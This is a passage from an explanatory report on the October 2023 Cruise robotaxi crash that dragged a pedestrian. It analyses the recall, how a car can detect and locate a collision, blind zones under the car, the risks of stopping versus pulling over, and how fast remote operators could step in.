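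The proposed fix covered people underneath the car or just outside its "nearfield", the area very close to the vehicle. As Quinn Emanuel describes it, the fix would not have changed the rule that let the car pull over after a side impact.

### Recall 23E-086

Cruise filed its recall on 2 November 2023, though the version in NHTSA's records, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), is dated 7 November. The report covers 950 units of the driverless software that contained the Collision Detection Subsystem, produced between 26 October 2021 and 26 October 2023. Cruise estimated that all of them had the defect, which was in the software's design. The software had been in use for about two years.

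In the recall, Cruise described the defect as a car attempting to pull over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response", such as after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground, and said that this could increase the risk of injury. This description is closer to Exponent's view of the crash than to Koopman's, because it treats the pullover as a sound response that the software chose at the wrong time. The recall lists the cause of the defect only as "NR", for "not reported", and does not mention the map error.

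Cruise responded by updating the same subsystem. It said that with the update the car "would have remained stationary during the October 2 incident". It had already installed the update on its test fleet, which had human supervisors, and promised to install it on the driverless cars before they returned to service.

Cruise did not disclose what the update changed. It may have improved how the software located an impact, or made the car remain stopped after a wider range of collisions. If Cruise made only the first change, a car that correctly identified a side impact could still have pulled over while someone lay beside its wheels.

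When NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, no version of Cruise's automated driving system was running on public roads. The only published evidence that the remedy worked is Cruise's statement about how the updated car would have behaved in this one crash.

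## How can a car tell that it has hit a person, and where that person is?

On 2 October, the Cruise car detected that it had hit something but placed the impact on the wrong part of the vehicle. Engineers who build robots to work beside people treat detecting contact and locating it as separate problems, because a machine can do the first without the second.

### The stages of a collision

*Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) divides a collision into seven phases. The first is the time before contact, when the robot may still avoid the person. The last begins once the robot has reached a safe condition and has to decide whether to resume its task. The table compares the five phases in between with the Cruise car's results.

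| Stage | Question | Cruise car on 2 October |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Has there been contact? | Correct |
| Isolation | Where on the machine is the contact? | Wrong (side instead of front) |
| Identification | How strong is the force, and in which direction? | Not published |
| Classification | What kind of collision is it, for example light or severe? | Possible person, but a milder response because of the side label |
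| Reaction | What should the machine do now? | Pullover instead of emergency stop |

The Cruise error was therefore an error in isolation, which is serious because later stages build on that one. Haddadin and his co-authors want a robot's reaction to draw on the location, force and type of the contact, so a robot with the wrong location may choose a reaction suited to a different collision.

Working out which part of a machine was hit is difficult even in a laboratory. *Collision Isolation and Identification Using Proprioceptive Sensing for Parallel Robots* (2023) describes a method for a robot in which several jointed arms carry one platform. In simulation, the method identified the right part of the robot 97% of the time. In real experiments, where the force estimates were less exact, a neural network did so 84% of the time. For cars, Ebert, Feld and Dorfmeister (2017), in *Segmented and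 Directional Impact Detection for Parked Vehicles using Mobile Devices*, used a smartphone's motion sensors to work out which segment of a parked car something had hit.

These methods all locate a contact by measuring how the machine moves or strains when something pushes it. Cruise's software instead relied on its earlier lidar tracking, as Exponent's *Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2023) describes. Such tracking can work well for a car or a cyclist in clear view, but it is weakest for a person right in front of the bumper. A contact sensor could have provided a separate check.

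### How little a person slows a car

An accelerometer measures changes in the car's speed, and airbag systems have long used accelerometers to detect a crash with another vehicle or a wall. A person is much lighter than either. Suppose a car of 1,800 kg, traveling at 8.3 m/s (18.6 mph, the Cruise car's speed at impact), hits a stationary person of 70 kg, who then moves along at the car's speed. Momentum, which is mass times speed, is the same before and after:

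1,800 × 8.3 = (1,800 + 70) × v

This gives v = 7.99 m/s, so the car slows by about 0.3 m/s. Braking at 0.44 g, the Cruise car's average during its first stop, slows it by the same amount in 0.07 seconds.

The calculation ignores the brakes and road friction, and it assumes that the person's whole body quickly reaches the car's speed. But a standing pedestrian usually tips onto the hood, which spreads the push over a longer time, and someone lying on the road may slide partly under the car.

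At first, the car may be pushing only a leg. Zander, Dausse and colleagues compare several artificial legs for testing pedestrian sensors in *Development of a Standard for Deployable Pedestrian Protection Systems*. The lightest weighs 6.7 kg and represents the people who are hardest to detect. In the same calculation, this leg slows the car by only 0.03 m/s.

Suppose the edge of a pothole pushes a wheel backward with a force of 2,500 newtons for 0.02 seconds. That also slows the car by about 0.03 m/s. An alarm set to trigger at 0.1 m/s will detect the full-body impact but miss the leg. If the threshold is lowered to 0.02 m/s, the alarm will detect the leg, but the pothole will trigger it too.

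If a fleet drives a million miles a month and meets ten potholes or bumps per mile, a false alarm at just one bump in 10,000 would cause 1,000 needless stops a month. Haddadin and his co-authors call the choice of threshold a major practical problem for robots as well, and cars also have to deal with potholes, which a robot arm in a factory does not.

Vendors report the same overlap on real roads. According to Nauto's *Collision & Claim Management Series (Part 1)*, 16% of the collisions the company detected in customers' fleets in 2018 registered less than 1 g, while one ordinary turn into a parking lot registered 0.953 g. Nauto sells collision detection, and its count leaves out any collision its system missed, so the true share of faint impacts may be higher. Toyota Connected's *Micro-Collision Detection* describes standard in-vehicle technology as not designed for bumps below the usual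 thresholds, and lists false positives among the main challenges in detecting them.

*Research of Bicyclist Detection by Enhanced Pedestrian Detection System with ADAS*, a study from Honda's research division by Umezawa, Okamura and colleagues, found that an impact produces acceleration over a short time, whereas a rough road tends to produce it over a longer one. Software can use that difference to rule out some potholes without raising the detection threshold for all signals.

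Hard braking makes the accelerometer signal harder to interpret. During the Cruise car's first stop, measured deceleration peaked at 1.17 g, well above the average. Exponent's published text does not separate the effect of the brakes from the effect of hitting the woman.

### Sensors in the bumper

Some ordinary cars already detect contact with a pedestrian so that they can lift the rear of the hood within a fraction of a second, which leaves more space between the pedestrian's head and the hard parts of the engine. *Pop-Up Hood Pedestrian Protection* (Ames and Martin) lists the contact sensors that carmakers use in the bumper: accelerometers, pressure tubes, and strips whose electrical properties change when pressed. The software then uses the impact pulse to distinguish a leg from something like a pole.

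A pressure tube is a flexible silicone tube full of air, with a pressure sensor at each end. An impact squeezes the tube and sends a pressure wave through the air to both sensors, according to *FE-based simulation and validation of a pedestrian impact detection system* (Zeng, 2025), a master's thesis done at Volvo Cars. According to Bosch's *Pressure tube sensor*, the system can trigger the hood 10 to 15 milliseconds after the impact.

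The tube can also help locate the impact. A signal from it means that something has pressed on the front of the car, and Continental's *Pressure Based Pedestrian Protection System* explains that the signal's travel time shows where on the bumper the impact was. If the wave moves at speed c and reaches one sensor a time Δt before the other, the impact was c × Δt ÷ 2 from the middle of the tube, toward the sensor that responded first. At 340 m/s, the speed of sound in Zeng's model, an impact half a meter to the left of center reaches the left sensor about 3 milliseconds before the right one. *Holistic approach pedestrian protection and crash sensing* describes a bumper sensor from the company IEE that measures the object's width as well as its location, which could help distinguish a leg from a tree.

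These systems are designed to do less than a robotaxi needs. Many do not lift the hood below about 25 km/h (16 mph), and the Cruise car never went faster than 7.7 mph while dragging the woman. That limit reflects when lifting the hood is useful, and the sensor may respond at lower speeds. Zeng reports that the manufacturer linked the usual trigger pressure, 25 millibars, to an impact at about 25 km/h. But in a test rig with a 7.95 kg metal cylinder, the pressure came close to that level at only 9 km/h. The rig had no outer bumper cover and the cylinder was much harder than a leg, so the test does not show how slow an impact with a person the sensor could detect, but it suggests that developers could use the same hardware for slower contacts.

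Height is a bigger problem. Zander and colleagues tested impacts at about 46 and 52 cm above the ground, to represent heights that are difficult for typical bumper beams. Someone lying flat may be only half as high, so the beam could pass over them without their body touching the sensor. It is uncertain whether that would have happened on 2 October, because the front bumper did touch the woman and one of her legs was in the air.

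Coverage across the car is incomplete too. German accident data reviewed by Zander and other co-authors showed that pedestrians first made contact across the whole width of the front, but one proposal for the UN detection test would leave out the outer eighth of the car on each side. A front bumper sensor also can't detect a cyclist who falls against a rear door.

A conventional sensor at the bumper beam may miss a light contact. Honda's researchers explain that it responds only if the object pushes in that far, and a bicycle wheel may dent just the outer surface. *Optimization of design parameters* reports that the foam in the bumper also changes stiffness with temperature, which changes the output of a contact sensor inside it. The supplier Autoliv tried a sealed air tube to steady the signal.

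Cruise redacted the list of hardware its collision detection used, so outsiders cannot tell whether the car had contact sensors in its bumper, or whether the software received a signal from the front and gave it too little weight.

### Wheels, motors and sound

After the first impact, a car may have better evidence in its drivetrain. If the motor is pushing harder than the road and the slope require, something else is resisting the car. Roboticists detect collisions in a similar way, by comparing the force a motor applies with the force a model predicts for free movement.

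But the difference is small for a car. Dragging a 70 kg person over asphalt takes roughly 480 newtons, assuming friction is 70% of body weight. An 1,800 kg car needs about the same extra force to climb a 3% slope. A car with a good map could subtract the slope's effect, but loose gravel, a low tire or a curb would still distort the comparison. The resistance also changes if the body wedges under the chassis or takes some of the car's weight.

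Wheel speeds provide another clue, because a wheel that rests on or rubs against a body may slow, lock or spin. But ice, sand and worn parts also produce these signals, which engineers mainly use to control skids and detect faults. The survey by Haddadin and colleagues describes a method that treats a collision as a fault in the robot's motors, then uses the apparent fault to find the contact. Cruise's software did the reverse, attributing the effects of a real body to a broken sensor.

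Several of these signals in sequence are more informative than any one of them. A pothole can cause a jolt, and a wet road marking can make a wheel spin. But an unexplained jolt followed within four seconds by a spinning wheel, on a street where a pedestrian has just disappeared from view, has few harmless causes.

The patent *Low-impact collision detection* describes combining motion-sensor and wheel data, with a threshold that depends on the car's speed. Another patent, *Low impact crash detection for a vehicle*, includes a command that makes an autonomous vehicle slow or stop. The patents are not evidence that these ideas work or that any robotaxi uses them.

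Microphones could pick up a thud, a scrape or a scream that barely affects the accelerometers. Koopman quotes interview notes in which a remote operator, listening over the car's connection, said "You could see and hear the bumps". If that recollection is right, a microphone on the car picked up the collision clearly enough for a person in Arizona to recognize it. Software would have to distinguish such sounds from those of tires on a metal plate, a slammed door or a street argument, and a soft body makes less noise than a metal post. The car would also need several microphones to locate the sound well.

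### The ground the sensors cannot see

Cameras, lidar and radar can locate a person before contact, which most contact sensors cannot do. They work less well right next to the car, where its own body gets in the way.

Suppose a lidar sits on the roof, 1.9 meters above the road, and the front edge of the hood is 2 meters ahead of it and 0.9 meters high. (These are round numbers, not Cruise's dimensions.) The lowest line of sight that clears the hood drops half a meter for every meter forward, so it meets the road 1.8 meters in front of the car. The lidar loses sight of a person lying flat, about 25 cm high, when the bumper is 1.3 meters away. At 18.6 mph, the car covers that distance in 0.16 seconds. A leg raised to 50 cm stays in view until the car is 80 cm away.

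A lidar can therefore stop detecting someone's torso but still detect a raised leg, as the Cruise car's lidars did. Sensors lower on the bumper and sides make the blind zone smaller. They may still have trouble detecting an object that touches the car, because the object can cover the sensor or be closer than the shortest distance the sensor can measure.

Radar works in the dark and can measure how fast something is approaching. At very short range, however, reflections from the road and the car's own metal can hide the weaker reflection from a person. A motionless person is even harder to distinguish from the road because radar can't use a difference in speed to tell them apart.

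Cameras record more detail, but the software has to recognize what they show. At close range, an image may show only a shoe, a sleeve or half a leg, at night and from a strange angle. The Cruise car's software failed to track the woman even though her legs were in view of a side camera.

None of these sensors on the roof, sides or bumper has a full view under the car. Developers could add downward-facing cameras, short-range radar or contact strips under the chassis, but these would have to survive mud, salt, standing water and stones from the wheels. A camera there would also have little light, and a body pressed against the lens would block it completely. Contact strips don't need light, but they would have to ignore a plastic bag or a lump of snow.

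A car can also remember what was in the blind zone before it became blind.

### A person who disappears at close range

According to Koopman's timeline, the Cruise software lost track of the pedestrian 2.0 seconds before impact and regained her only intermittently. He calls this the "vanishing pedestrian" and argues that the software acted as though it had forgotten her. He writes that when the software loses track of someone another vehicle has just hit a few feet away, that person is likely still close by.

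The physics supports his argument. About 2.1 seconds passed between the last time the software correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian and the moment the car set off again. In that time, a healthy adult walking at 3 mph would cover about 9 feet, in plain view, and a badly injured person lying on the road would hardly move. If the car's sensors cannot find her in the area they cover, she is probably in a blind spot.

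Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability with new evidence, shows how much the car's memory of a pedestrian should affect its estimate of whether she is under it. The rule multiplies the prior odds that someone is under the car by how many times more likely the evidence is if someone is there than if nobody is.

Suppose a person under the car causes a noticeable jolt 80% of the time, while the road alone causes one 2% of the time. A jolt then multiplies the odds by 40. The car's sensors next show nobody nearby. If someone is underneath, this happens 90% of the time because of the blind zone. If nobody is underneath, the chance of an empty view depends on what happened a moment earlier:

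- **No pedestrian was near the car.** An empty view is normal, with a probability of, say, 99%. It multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.9.
- **A vehicle has just hit a pedestrian beside the car.** If she is not underneath, she should be lying where the sensors can detect her, so an empty view has a probability of only 10%. It multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9.

| What happened a moment earlier | Starting probability that someone is underneath | After the jolt | After the sensors show nobody |
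|---|---|---|---|
| No pedestrian near the car | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Struck pedestrian lost from tracking | 20% | 91% | 99% |

All of these inputs are invented, and the method assumes that the jolt and the empty view are independent pieces of evidence. But the conclusion does not depend much on the starting probability of 20%. If it were 2%, the jolt and the empty view would still raise it to about 88%.

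If a car still has a record of the pedestrian when its sensors no longer detect her, the empty view is a warning, because she must be somewhere the sensors can't see. Without that record, the empty view is weak evidence that the way is clear.

Honda's researchers built a limited version of this reasoning into their bumper system. When radar and camera data indicate that a collision with a cyclist is unavoidable, the system lowers the threshold for the contact sensors, so that a faint touch counts as an impact. If the cyclist gets clear, the system raises the threshold again. The researchers lowered it only for cyclists, because lowering it for every object would have made the system less reliable. In their crash tests and simulations at 25 km/h, the impact with a cyclist crossing in front of the car was often too weak to reach the normal threshold but did reach the lowered one.

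A robotaxi could do the same with memory, but it would need limits. Pedestrians in cities often pass behind parked vans, and a car that waited for each of them to reappear would hardly move. The case for remembering a person is much stronger when the car has detected contact, or when the missing person was falling, lying down or hit by another vehicle within a few feet of the car. These events are rare enough that a cautious rule would delay traffic very little.

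Such a rule needs software that keeps a possible person in its model of the street after it stops detecting them, and that updates the model with evidence from the wheels, motor and bumper. Haddadin and his co-authors made a similar point about robots in 2017, writing that the decision on how to proceed after a collision requires wider information about the surroundings and cannot come from the motor controls alone. They called this still a relatively open problem.

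### What has anyone measured?

No robotaxi developer appears to have published how often its cars detect a person they touch at low speed or a person underneath them, and the 2025 and 2026 literature does not seem to contain an independent measurement. Without such data, outsiders cannot tell whether the detection rate is 50% or 99.9%.

The closest recent work addresses other problems. Zeng's experiments compare a simulated pressure tube with a real one, mostly in a rig rather than on a whole car. *SafePR* (2025) covers contact between people and robots, and includes a step that detects when the robot has clamped something. Detecting a person trapped under a car is a similar problem, but a robot's joints and a car's chassis differ too much for the results of that step to apply to cars.

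Robotics researchers have gone further in sharing data. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) reports tests on a four-legged robot with an arm, and came with public recordings of more than 400 collisions so that other groups could compare methods. A similar collection for cars could use dummies in different positions, including flat on the road and against a wheel, at speeds from a crawl upward. It would also need recordings of many miles of ordinary driving, because a detection rate means little without a count of false alarms.

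Ames and Martin found no published protocol that fully tested whether pop-up hoods would work in real collisions. In one case they mention, Euro NCAP, Europe's consumer crash-test program, assessed a 2010 Jaguar XF without its pop-up hood because the bumper sensors did not meet the program's standards. Zander and colleagues describe UN amendments that would add a detection test, but the test uses an artificial leg at the lowest speed at which the hood should lift, so a car could pass it and still fail to detect someone lying in front of its bumper.

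## When does moving out of the road do more harm than stopping?

A car that has just hit something often has to stay or move without knowing whether anyone is underneath it. Pulling over is a recovery action, a step a machine takes by itself after a fault or an accident to reach a safer state. It usually helps, since a car with a failing sensor is safer at the curb than in the middle of the road.

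A recovery action such as pulling over is most likely to cause further harm when the first event has made the system's model of its surroundings wrong and the action relies on that model. In San Francisco, the collision put a person where the lidars could barely detect her, and the software wrongly recorded her as beside the car, which made pulling over seem more reasonable than it was.

A wrong interpretation of a crash can be more dangerous than a broken sensor. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) gives the example of a car that loses critical sensors when it hits a deer. It may be unable to detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear, so stopping in its lane may be its best option. That car can detect that it has lost data, but the Cruise car's sensors all worked, so its fault monitoring initially gave no sign that the side-impact label might be wrong.

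Braking to a halt relies far less on the robotaxi's picture of its surroundings than driving to the curb does.

### Restart rules for machines

Factories have long dealt with this problem. Machinery rules forbid a machine to restart automatically after an emergency stop. In Europe these rules are in a 2006 directive, which *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces from January 2027. Releasing the stop button only makes a restart possible, and somebody then has to give a separate start command. A worker may have pressed the button because a colleague's arm was in the mechanism, and the machine usually cannot detect whether the arm is out.

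Engineers treat clamping as a special case for robots that work beside people. Stopping is usually enough when an arm bumps someone who can step back. But if the arm has pinned a hand against a table, it may keep pressing after it stops, and may press harder if it resumes its task. The arm needs to back off or go slack to release the hand.

A car with someone under it can't move safely, because rolling forward or backward may run over the person again. In San Francisco, the rescuers kept the car in place and lifted it off the woman.

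Driverless cars have restart rules too, but they apply later. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) is an international standard for the maneuvers that bring a car to a minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin (2026) report in *Automated vehicles* that the standard always requires human interaction before the car resumes operation. The European Union's 2022 rules for automated driving are looser, since they allow the car's self-checks to confirm that it can operate safely. Under those rules, a car should stop after an accident and then aim for a minimal risk condition.

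Neither document governed Cruise in California in 2023, and probably neither would have prevented the dragging. Both restrict what a car does after it reaches its minimal risk condition. The Cruise car had not reached that condition when it moved, because its first stop was only a pause before the pullover. A factory rule applies to the stop itself, so under such a rule the car would have stayed put.

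### Braking after a crash

Many ordinary cars now brake by themselves after a serious collision. According to Volvo Cars' *Post-impact braking*, the car stops, keeps its hazard lights on and applies the parking brake. The driver can press the accelerator to override the braking and stop somewhere safer. Honda's system also limits propulsion, according to *About the Post-Collision Braking System*, which tells drivers to check their surroundings before parking somewhere safe.

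In both designs, the automation stops the car and a human who can look around decides whether to move it, whereas Cruise left both tasks to software.

The best evidence for this kind of braking comes from two engineers at General Motors, Cruise's parent company. Vitet and Schebdat, in *Safety Benefit Evaluation of Secondary Collision Mitigation Braking*, analyzed German records of about 24,000 cars in crashes. Cars that had more than one collision made up 21.5% of the total but accounted for 53% of the deaths. The engineers then took 1,848 events that followed a serious first impact, including further collisions, rollovers and impacts with vulnerable road users, and calculated whether braking would have stopped the car in time:

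| Braking after the first serious impact | Later events avoided |
|---|---|
| 0.3 g (moderate) | 9% |
| 0.6 g (strong) | 29% |
| 1.0 g (the most a car can achieve in perfect conditions) | 55% |

Of these events, 196 were impacts with vulnerable road users, and strong braking would have avoided about a third of them.

*Effectiveness of a post-crash braking system in rear-end collisions in Japan*, by Oga, Sakurai and colleagues, used drive recorders to estimate that the impact interrupted the driver's braking in 64% of rear-end collisions and that automatic braking would prevent a secondary collision in 21% of cases. Both estimates are based on past crashes. Comparing secondary crashes in cars with and without the system would provide stronger evidence.

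The systems in these cars would not have helped the woman in San Francisco. Vitet and Schebdat assumed the brakes trigger only when an impact changes the car's speed by more than 18 km/h, enough to set off the airbags or seat-belt tensioners. By the earlier momentum estimate, hitting a pedestrian slows an 1,800 kg car by about 1 km/h.

The study's calculation also assumes that braking causes almost no new collisions. That is plausible for the first few seconds, but the calculation leaves out the danger to a car that stands in a traffic lane for several minutes. The study therefore supports stopping after a crash, but it doesn't show how long the car should stay there.

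### Reasons to clear the lane

The main reason to move is the speed of other traffic. Kröger and Brettin write that people do not usually consider a stop in a freeway lane safe, because the traffic behind is so much faster, and that there should be a strong incentive to reach the shoulder. Where a car stops can matter in a city too. *Predictive AEB Activation for Secondary Collision Risk Reduction* (2026) uses American and Japanese crash data to argue that automatic emergency braking can leave a car exposed to a second collision at some large intersections.

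Moving a stopped car has risks even when nobody is underneath it. Kröger and Brettin mention that a damaged car could swerve into a faster lane, that a remote operator could lose the connection halfway, and that drivers who have adjusted to a stationary car may be confused when it sets off. They accept that staying and moving will sometimes both be unacceptably risky. They worked out possible sequences for five causes of a stop in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people, and their risk levels are only illustrative. The paper is a useful catalog of the choices, but it cannot show how often each one goes wrong.

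A railway crossing is the clearest case for moving. Fire is another, because flames can kill a trapped person before anyone arrives, but it seems to be rare. Vitet and Schebdat found too few fires after crashes in the German records to analyze.

A stopped car can also hurt people who weren't involved in the crash. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless car that reportedly stopped in the road near a shooting in Austin, Texas, in which three people died and 14 went to the hospital. It blocked an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered the car out of the way.

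The paper's table lists 11 incidents or patterns of trouble with automated vehicles. Only one, a dragging that matches the San Francisco crash, clearly began with a car striking a pedestrian. The others mostly involve vehicles that stopped when their software was uncertain or failed to follow directions from people. They are good evidence against stopping whenever the software is uncertain, but weak evidence against a short hold used only after a car has touched something.

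### The pressure on Cruise in 2023

San Francisco's transit agency complained in 2023 that robotaxis repeatedly made unplanned stops in travel lanes, blocking cars, buses and streetcars. That August, about ten Cruise cars stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of North Beach and could not clear the road. A few days later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger, and the state asked the company to scale back its operations.

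Koopman speculates that Cruise made its cars pull over so readily because of this criticism. Cruise said in its recall filing that it aimed to limit disruption, which gives this explanation some support.

Cruise began producing software with this collision subsystem in October 2021, almost two years before the North Beach incident, so that incident probably did not prompt the design. Earlier complaints may have influenced it, or Cruise may have changed the pullover criteria later. The public record does not connect any particular complaint to the design.

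### What "minimal risk" leaves out

Koopman objects that a minimal risk condition is "at best, a relative statement", and notes that SAE J3016, the industry document that defines the term, explicitly excludes safety from its scope. The definition also covers only the risk of a crash. When a person is already under the car, the crash has happened, and the remaining danger is that the car will move. A car at the curb with someone under its rear wheels could therefore satisfy the definition.

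Industry guidance from before the San Francisco crash has the same gap. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) lists parking outside the traffic lane as the preferred action when a failure prevents a car from finishing its trip. It accepts a stop in the lane under certain conditions, including after a crash that leaves the car too damaged to move out of traffic. It does not mention a car that can still drive but has a person beneath it.

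The Stanford Center for Internet and Society also criticizes the term, because if it covers any stop a car is capable of, every car that can stop will achieve it. It proposes separating the condition a car can attain from the one it should be expected to attain. The latter would be a stop outside the active lane, unless the driving environment or a part of the vehicle other than its ADS prevents this.

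That would hold developers to a higher standard after most failures, but it could have led the Cruise car to pull toward the curb. The car would be exempt from having to leave the lane only if "driving environment" included a person under the car, and a designer could easily miss that reading.

A stationary car can also be unsafe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that stopping does not necessarily reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If every car had to stay where it stopped after every contact, some would be left on railway crossings or in the fast lane at night, and people would be injured there too. Koopman proposes only a brief wait.

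### Weighing the two risks

We can write the choice as a comparison of expected harms. The car should move only if

chance that someone is under or against the car × harm of moving < chance of a second crash while waiting × harm of that crash

There seems to be no published figure for how often another vehicle hits a stopped robotaxi per minute of waiting, so all the inputs below are assumptions. Harm is on a scale where 1 is a minor collision at city speed and 10 is a person being dragged or run over. The stopped robotaxi waits one minute.

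| Assumed input | 25 mph street | Freeway lane |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a second crash during the wait | 0.01% | 1% |
| Harm of that crash | 1 | 20 |
| Harm of moving with someone under or against the car | 10 | 10 |
| **Move only if the chance that someone is there is below** | **0.001%** | **2%** |

The last row is the first row times the second, divided by the third. For the freeway, that is 1% × 20 ÷ 10 = 2%.

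The earlier Bayes' rule example, which also used invented inputs, gave two probabilities to compare with these limits. After an unexplained jolt with no pedestrian nearby, the chance that someone was under the car was about 0.4%. This is far above the limit for the street, so the car should stay stopped there, but below the limit for the freeway, so it should move there. After a struck pedestrian disappeared from tracking, the chance was about 99%, so the car should stay stopped on either road.

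The answer for the San Francisco crash hardly depends on the assumptions. Even if a second crash were 1,000 times as likely as in the table, the limit for the street would rise only to 1%.

The choice is less clear on the freeway. If someone is almost certainly under the car, the chance of a second crash would have to reach about 50% before moving became the better choice. But a truck that hits the car could also kill the person underneath. If that doubles the harm of the second crash to 40, the threshold falls to about 25%, and the risk might be that high for a car stopped just past a blind curve at night. On a railway crossing with a train approaching, a second crash is nearly certain, so moving could be right even with someone underneath.

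The comparison leaves out the added harm of waiting when an ambulance is blocked or a fire is spreading. It also leaves out the danger from traffic that remains after a pullover, which makes moving look better than it is.

A deeper weakness of this rule is that the car has to estimate the chance that someone is there using a picture of the scene that the collision may have just made wrong. Under this rule, the Cruise software might still have driven off on 2 October, because it might have put the chance that the woman was underneath close to zero. Designers could set a minimum for that estimate after any contact with a possible person, and let the software go below it only when separate evidence shows that the space is clear.

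### A short hold, and evidence before moving

A short hold after every contact would cause few crashes and little delay on city streets. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that, with the old software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Assuming its cars touched something every 50,000 miles and waited one minute each time, they would make 200 to 2,000 holds for each such collision. At the assumed city-street crash risk of 0.01% per minute stopped, those holds would lead to 0.02 to 0.2 further crashes, most of them minor. A fleet driving a million miles a month would block a lane for about 20 minutes a month.

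A timer alone would only have delayed the dragging, because the woman would still have been under the car a minute later. The car needs confirmation that it is safe to move, and an empty camera view is not enough when the missing person may be in a blind spot.

The car would have stronger evidence that no one is underneath if it detected the person it hit standing well away, as with the student in Santa Monica who walked to the curb, or if it could tell that the object was a traffic cone. A developer could also fit sensors under the chassis, if they proved reliable enough. Otherwise, the car would have to wait for a human to confirm that the space is clear.

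How long the car holds can depend on the road. In a live freeway lane, it might wait only a few seconds if it has no record of a person nearby, and much longer if it has one. Hazard lights make waiting somewhat safer on any road, and the company can direct its other cars away from the scene so they do not add to the blockage.

When a car has to move before anyone can check for a person underneath, such as on a railway crossing, it could creep forward and stop at the first unexplained resistance, unless a train is about to hit it. The Cruise car's traction control recorded resistance about two seconds before the car entered the degraded state that stopped it. If the software had treated that resistance as a possible person, the car would still have dragged the pedestrian, but probably a shorter distance.

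## Can a remote operator decide whether the car may move?

When a car's sensors cannot show whether someone is underneath, remote staff may be able to find out by looking through the cameras, replaying the impact and talking to people in the street. But they can decide whether the car moves only if it stays stopped until they respond, and Cruise's car moved without waiting for them.

### Cruise's remote staff on 2 October

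According to Koopman's timeline, the car sent a three-second clip of the collision to the remote assistance center in Arizona within seconds of the impact. Staff there connected to the car's video and audio within about five seconds, when the car was already dragging the woman. One operator remembered seeing and hearing the bumps, and another recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Neither account is verified, because one operator declined an interview with Quinn Emanuel and the other did not reply.

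The car first stopped for about 0.05 seconds, which is less time than a signal from remote staff needs to reach a car. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), an inquiry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey into seven developers of driverless vehicles, reports a shortest delay of 0.08 seconds, from Motional's remote staff to its vehicles. An operator already watching this car at the moment of impact would probably still have been too late, because the car moved off after 1.83 seconds and Exponent's range for human reaction times starts at 2 seconds.

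Remote staff could hardly have shortened the dragging either. Suppose an operator connected 5 seconds after the impact, reacted in 2 seconds and lost 0.3 seconds to transmission. The stop command would have reached the car at 7.3 seconds, when the car had already been slowing for 1.5 seconds because of its mismatched wheel speeds. If the wheels had turned normally, the car would have needed about 9 seconds at 7.7 mph to cover its programmed limit of 100 feet, and the same command could have spared the woman more than 30 feet of dragging.

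On 16 October, Cruise told California officials that the car had moved automatically, and that remote input came only after the final stop, when staff confirmed the collision and spoke to first responders.

### How slowly the information traveled

At 9:32 pm, about three minutes after the impact, the car sent a 14-second video without sound. The video showed the collision but ended before the pullover, so anyone who relied on it could not have learned that the car had moved again.

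Koopman found no sign that Cruise called the emergency services, and argues that remote staff should call them as soon as they have any reason to suspect an injury. By 9:37 pm, responders were talking to the remote center through the car. According to a partial transcript that Quinn Emanuel describes, they asked the operator several times to keep the car parked, and to power it down. This is the first instruction from any person in the published record to keep the car still, and it came about eight minutes after the impact.

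At 9:49 pm, Cruise's incident team rated the crash "Sev-1", which Koopman says means a minor collision. Cruise raised it to the top level, "Sev-0", at about 11:30 pm and paged up to 200 more employees. Koopman attributes the first rating to input from the remote center, but neither he nor Quinn Emanuel explains why anyone would have called the injury minor.

Notes from a Cruise meeting the next morning include a proposed explanation for NHTSA, which was that remote staff had characterized the crash as a "minor collision" and that pulling over was therefore the designed response. That order of events is impossible because the car started moving before anyone could have rated the crash. The notes may confuse the software's severity estimate with the later human rating.

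Evidence from staff at the scene was also slow to reach the engineers. One contractor took more than 100 photos and videos, but Cruise told him to bring his phone in instead of uploading them to the usual channel. He believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. The files reached the company's database by 2:23 am. At 3:45 am, Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath. He had worked this out from the remote center's data, more than six hours after its staff had connected to the car. Cruise first interviewed those staff a week later.

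These delays did not injure the woman further, because the car had already stopped. But a remote assistant deciding whether a car may move needs the same evidence within seconds or minutes.

### How long would a human decision take?

A remote hold would keep the car still after its first stop until a person releases it. The table gives a rough time budget. The 5 seconds to connect and the 3-second clip come from the Cruise crash, and the other inputs are assumptions.

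| Step | Quick case (seconds) | Slow case (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| From contact until an assistant connects | 5 | 60 |
| Watching a recording of the impact | 3 | 15 |
| Checking the live views around the car | 10 | 60 |
| Asking someone at the scene to look underneath | 0 | 120 |
| Deciding and sending the answer | 2 | 5 |
| **Total** | **20** | **260** |

The quick case might fit a traffic cone lying in plain view. The San Francisco crash required something closer to the slow case, and possibly more time than that. If no bystander can or will look, the car has to wait for responders or company staff. On 2 October, responders were speaking to the remote center after about 8 minutes, and Cruise's first specialists arrived after 10 to 15.

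On a city street, at the 0.01% chance of a second crash per minute assumed earlier, a 260-second hold carries a risk of only about 0.04%. In a freeway lane, at 1% per minute, the risk is about 4%. A developer could therefore justify the slow procedure on a freeway only when there is a real chance that someone is under the car.

### What the hold depends on

The car must stay still by default. If the remote assistant is busy, confused or asleep, the car should not move, even after the brief wait that Koopman proposes is over.

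The connection to remote staff can also fail. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles are often designed to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off to the side of the road, when they cannot communicate with remote staff in time. This is sensible for an undamaged car in ordinary traffic, but after a collision, a dropped connection could trigger the same maneuver that dragged the woman in San Francisco. If a car that may have touched a person loses contact, it needs to stay stopped with its hazard lights on while the company alerts emergency services and sends someone to the scene. Responders also need a way to immobilize the car without the voice link.

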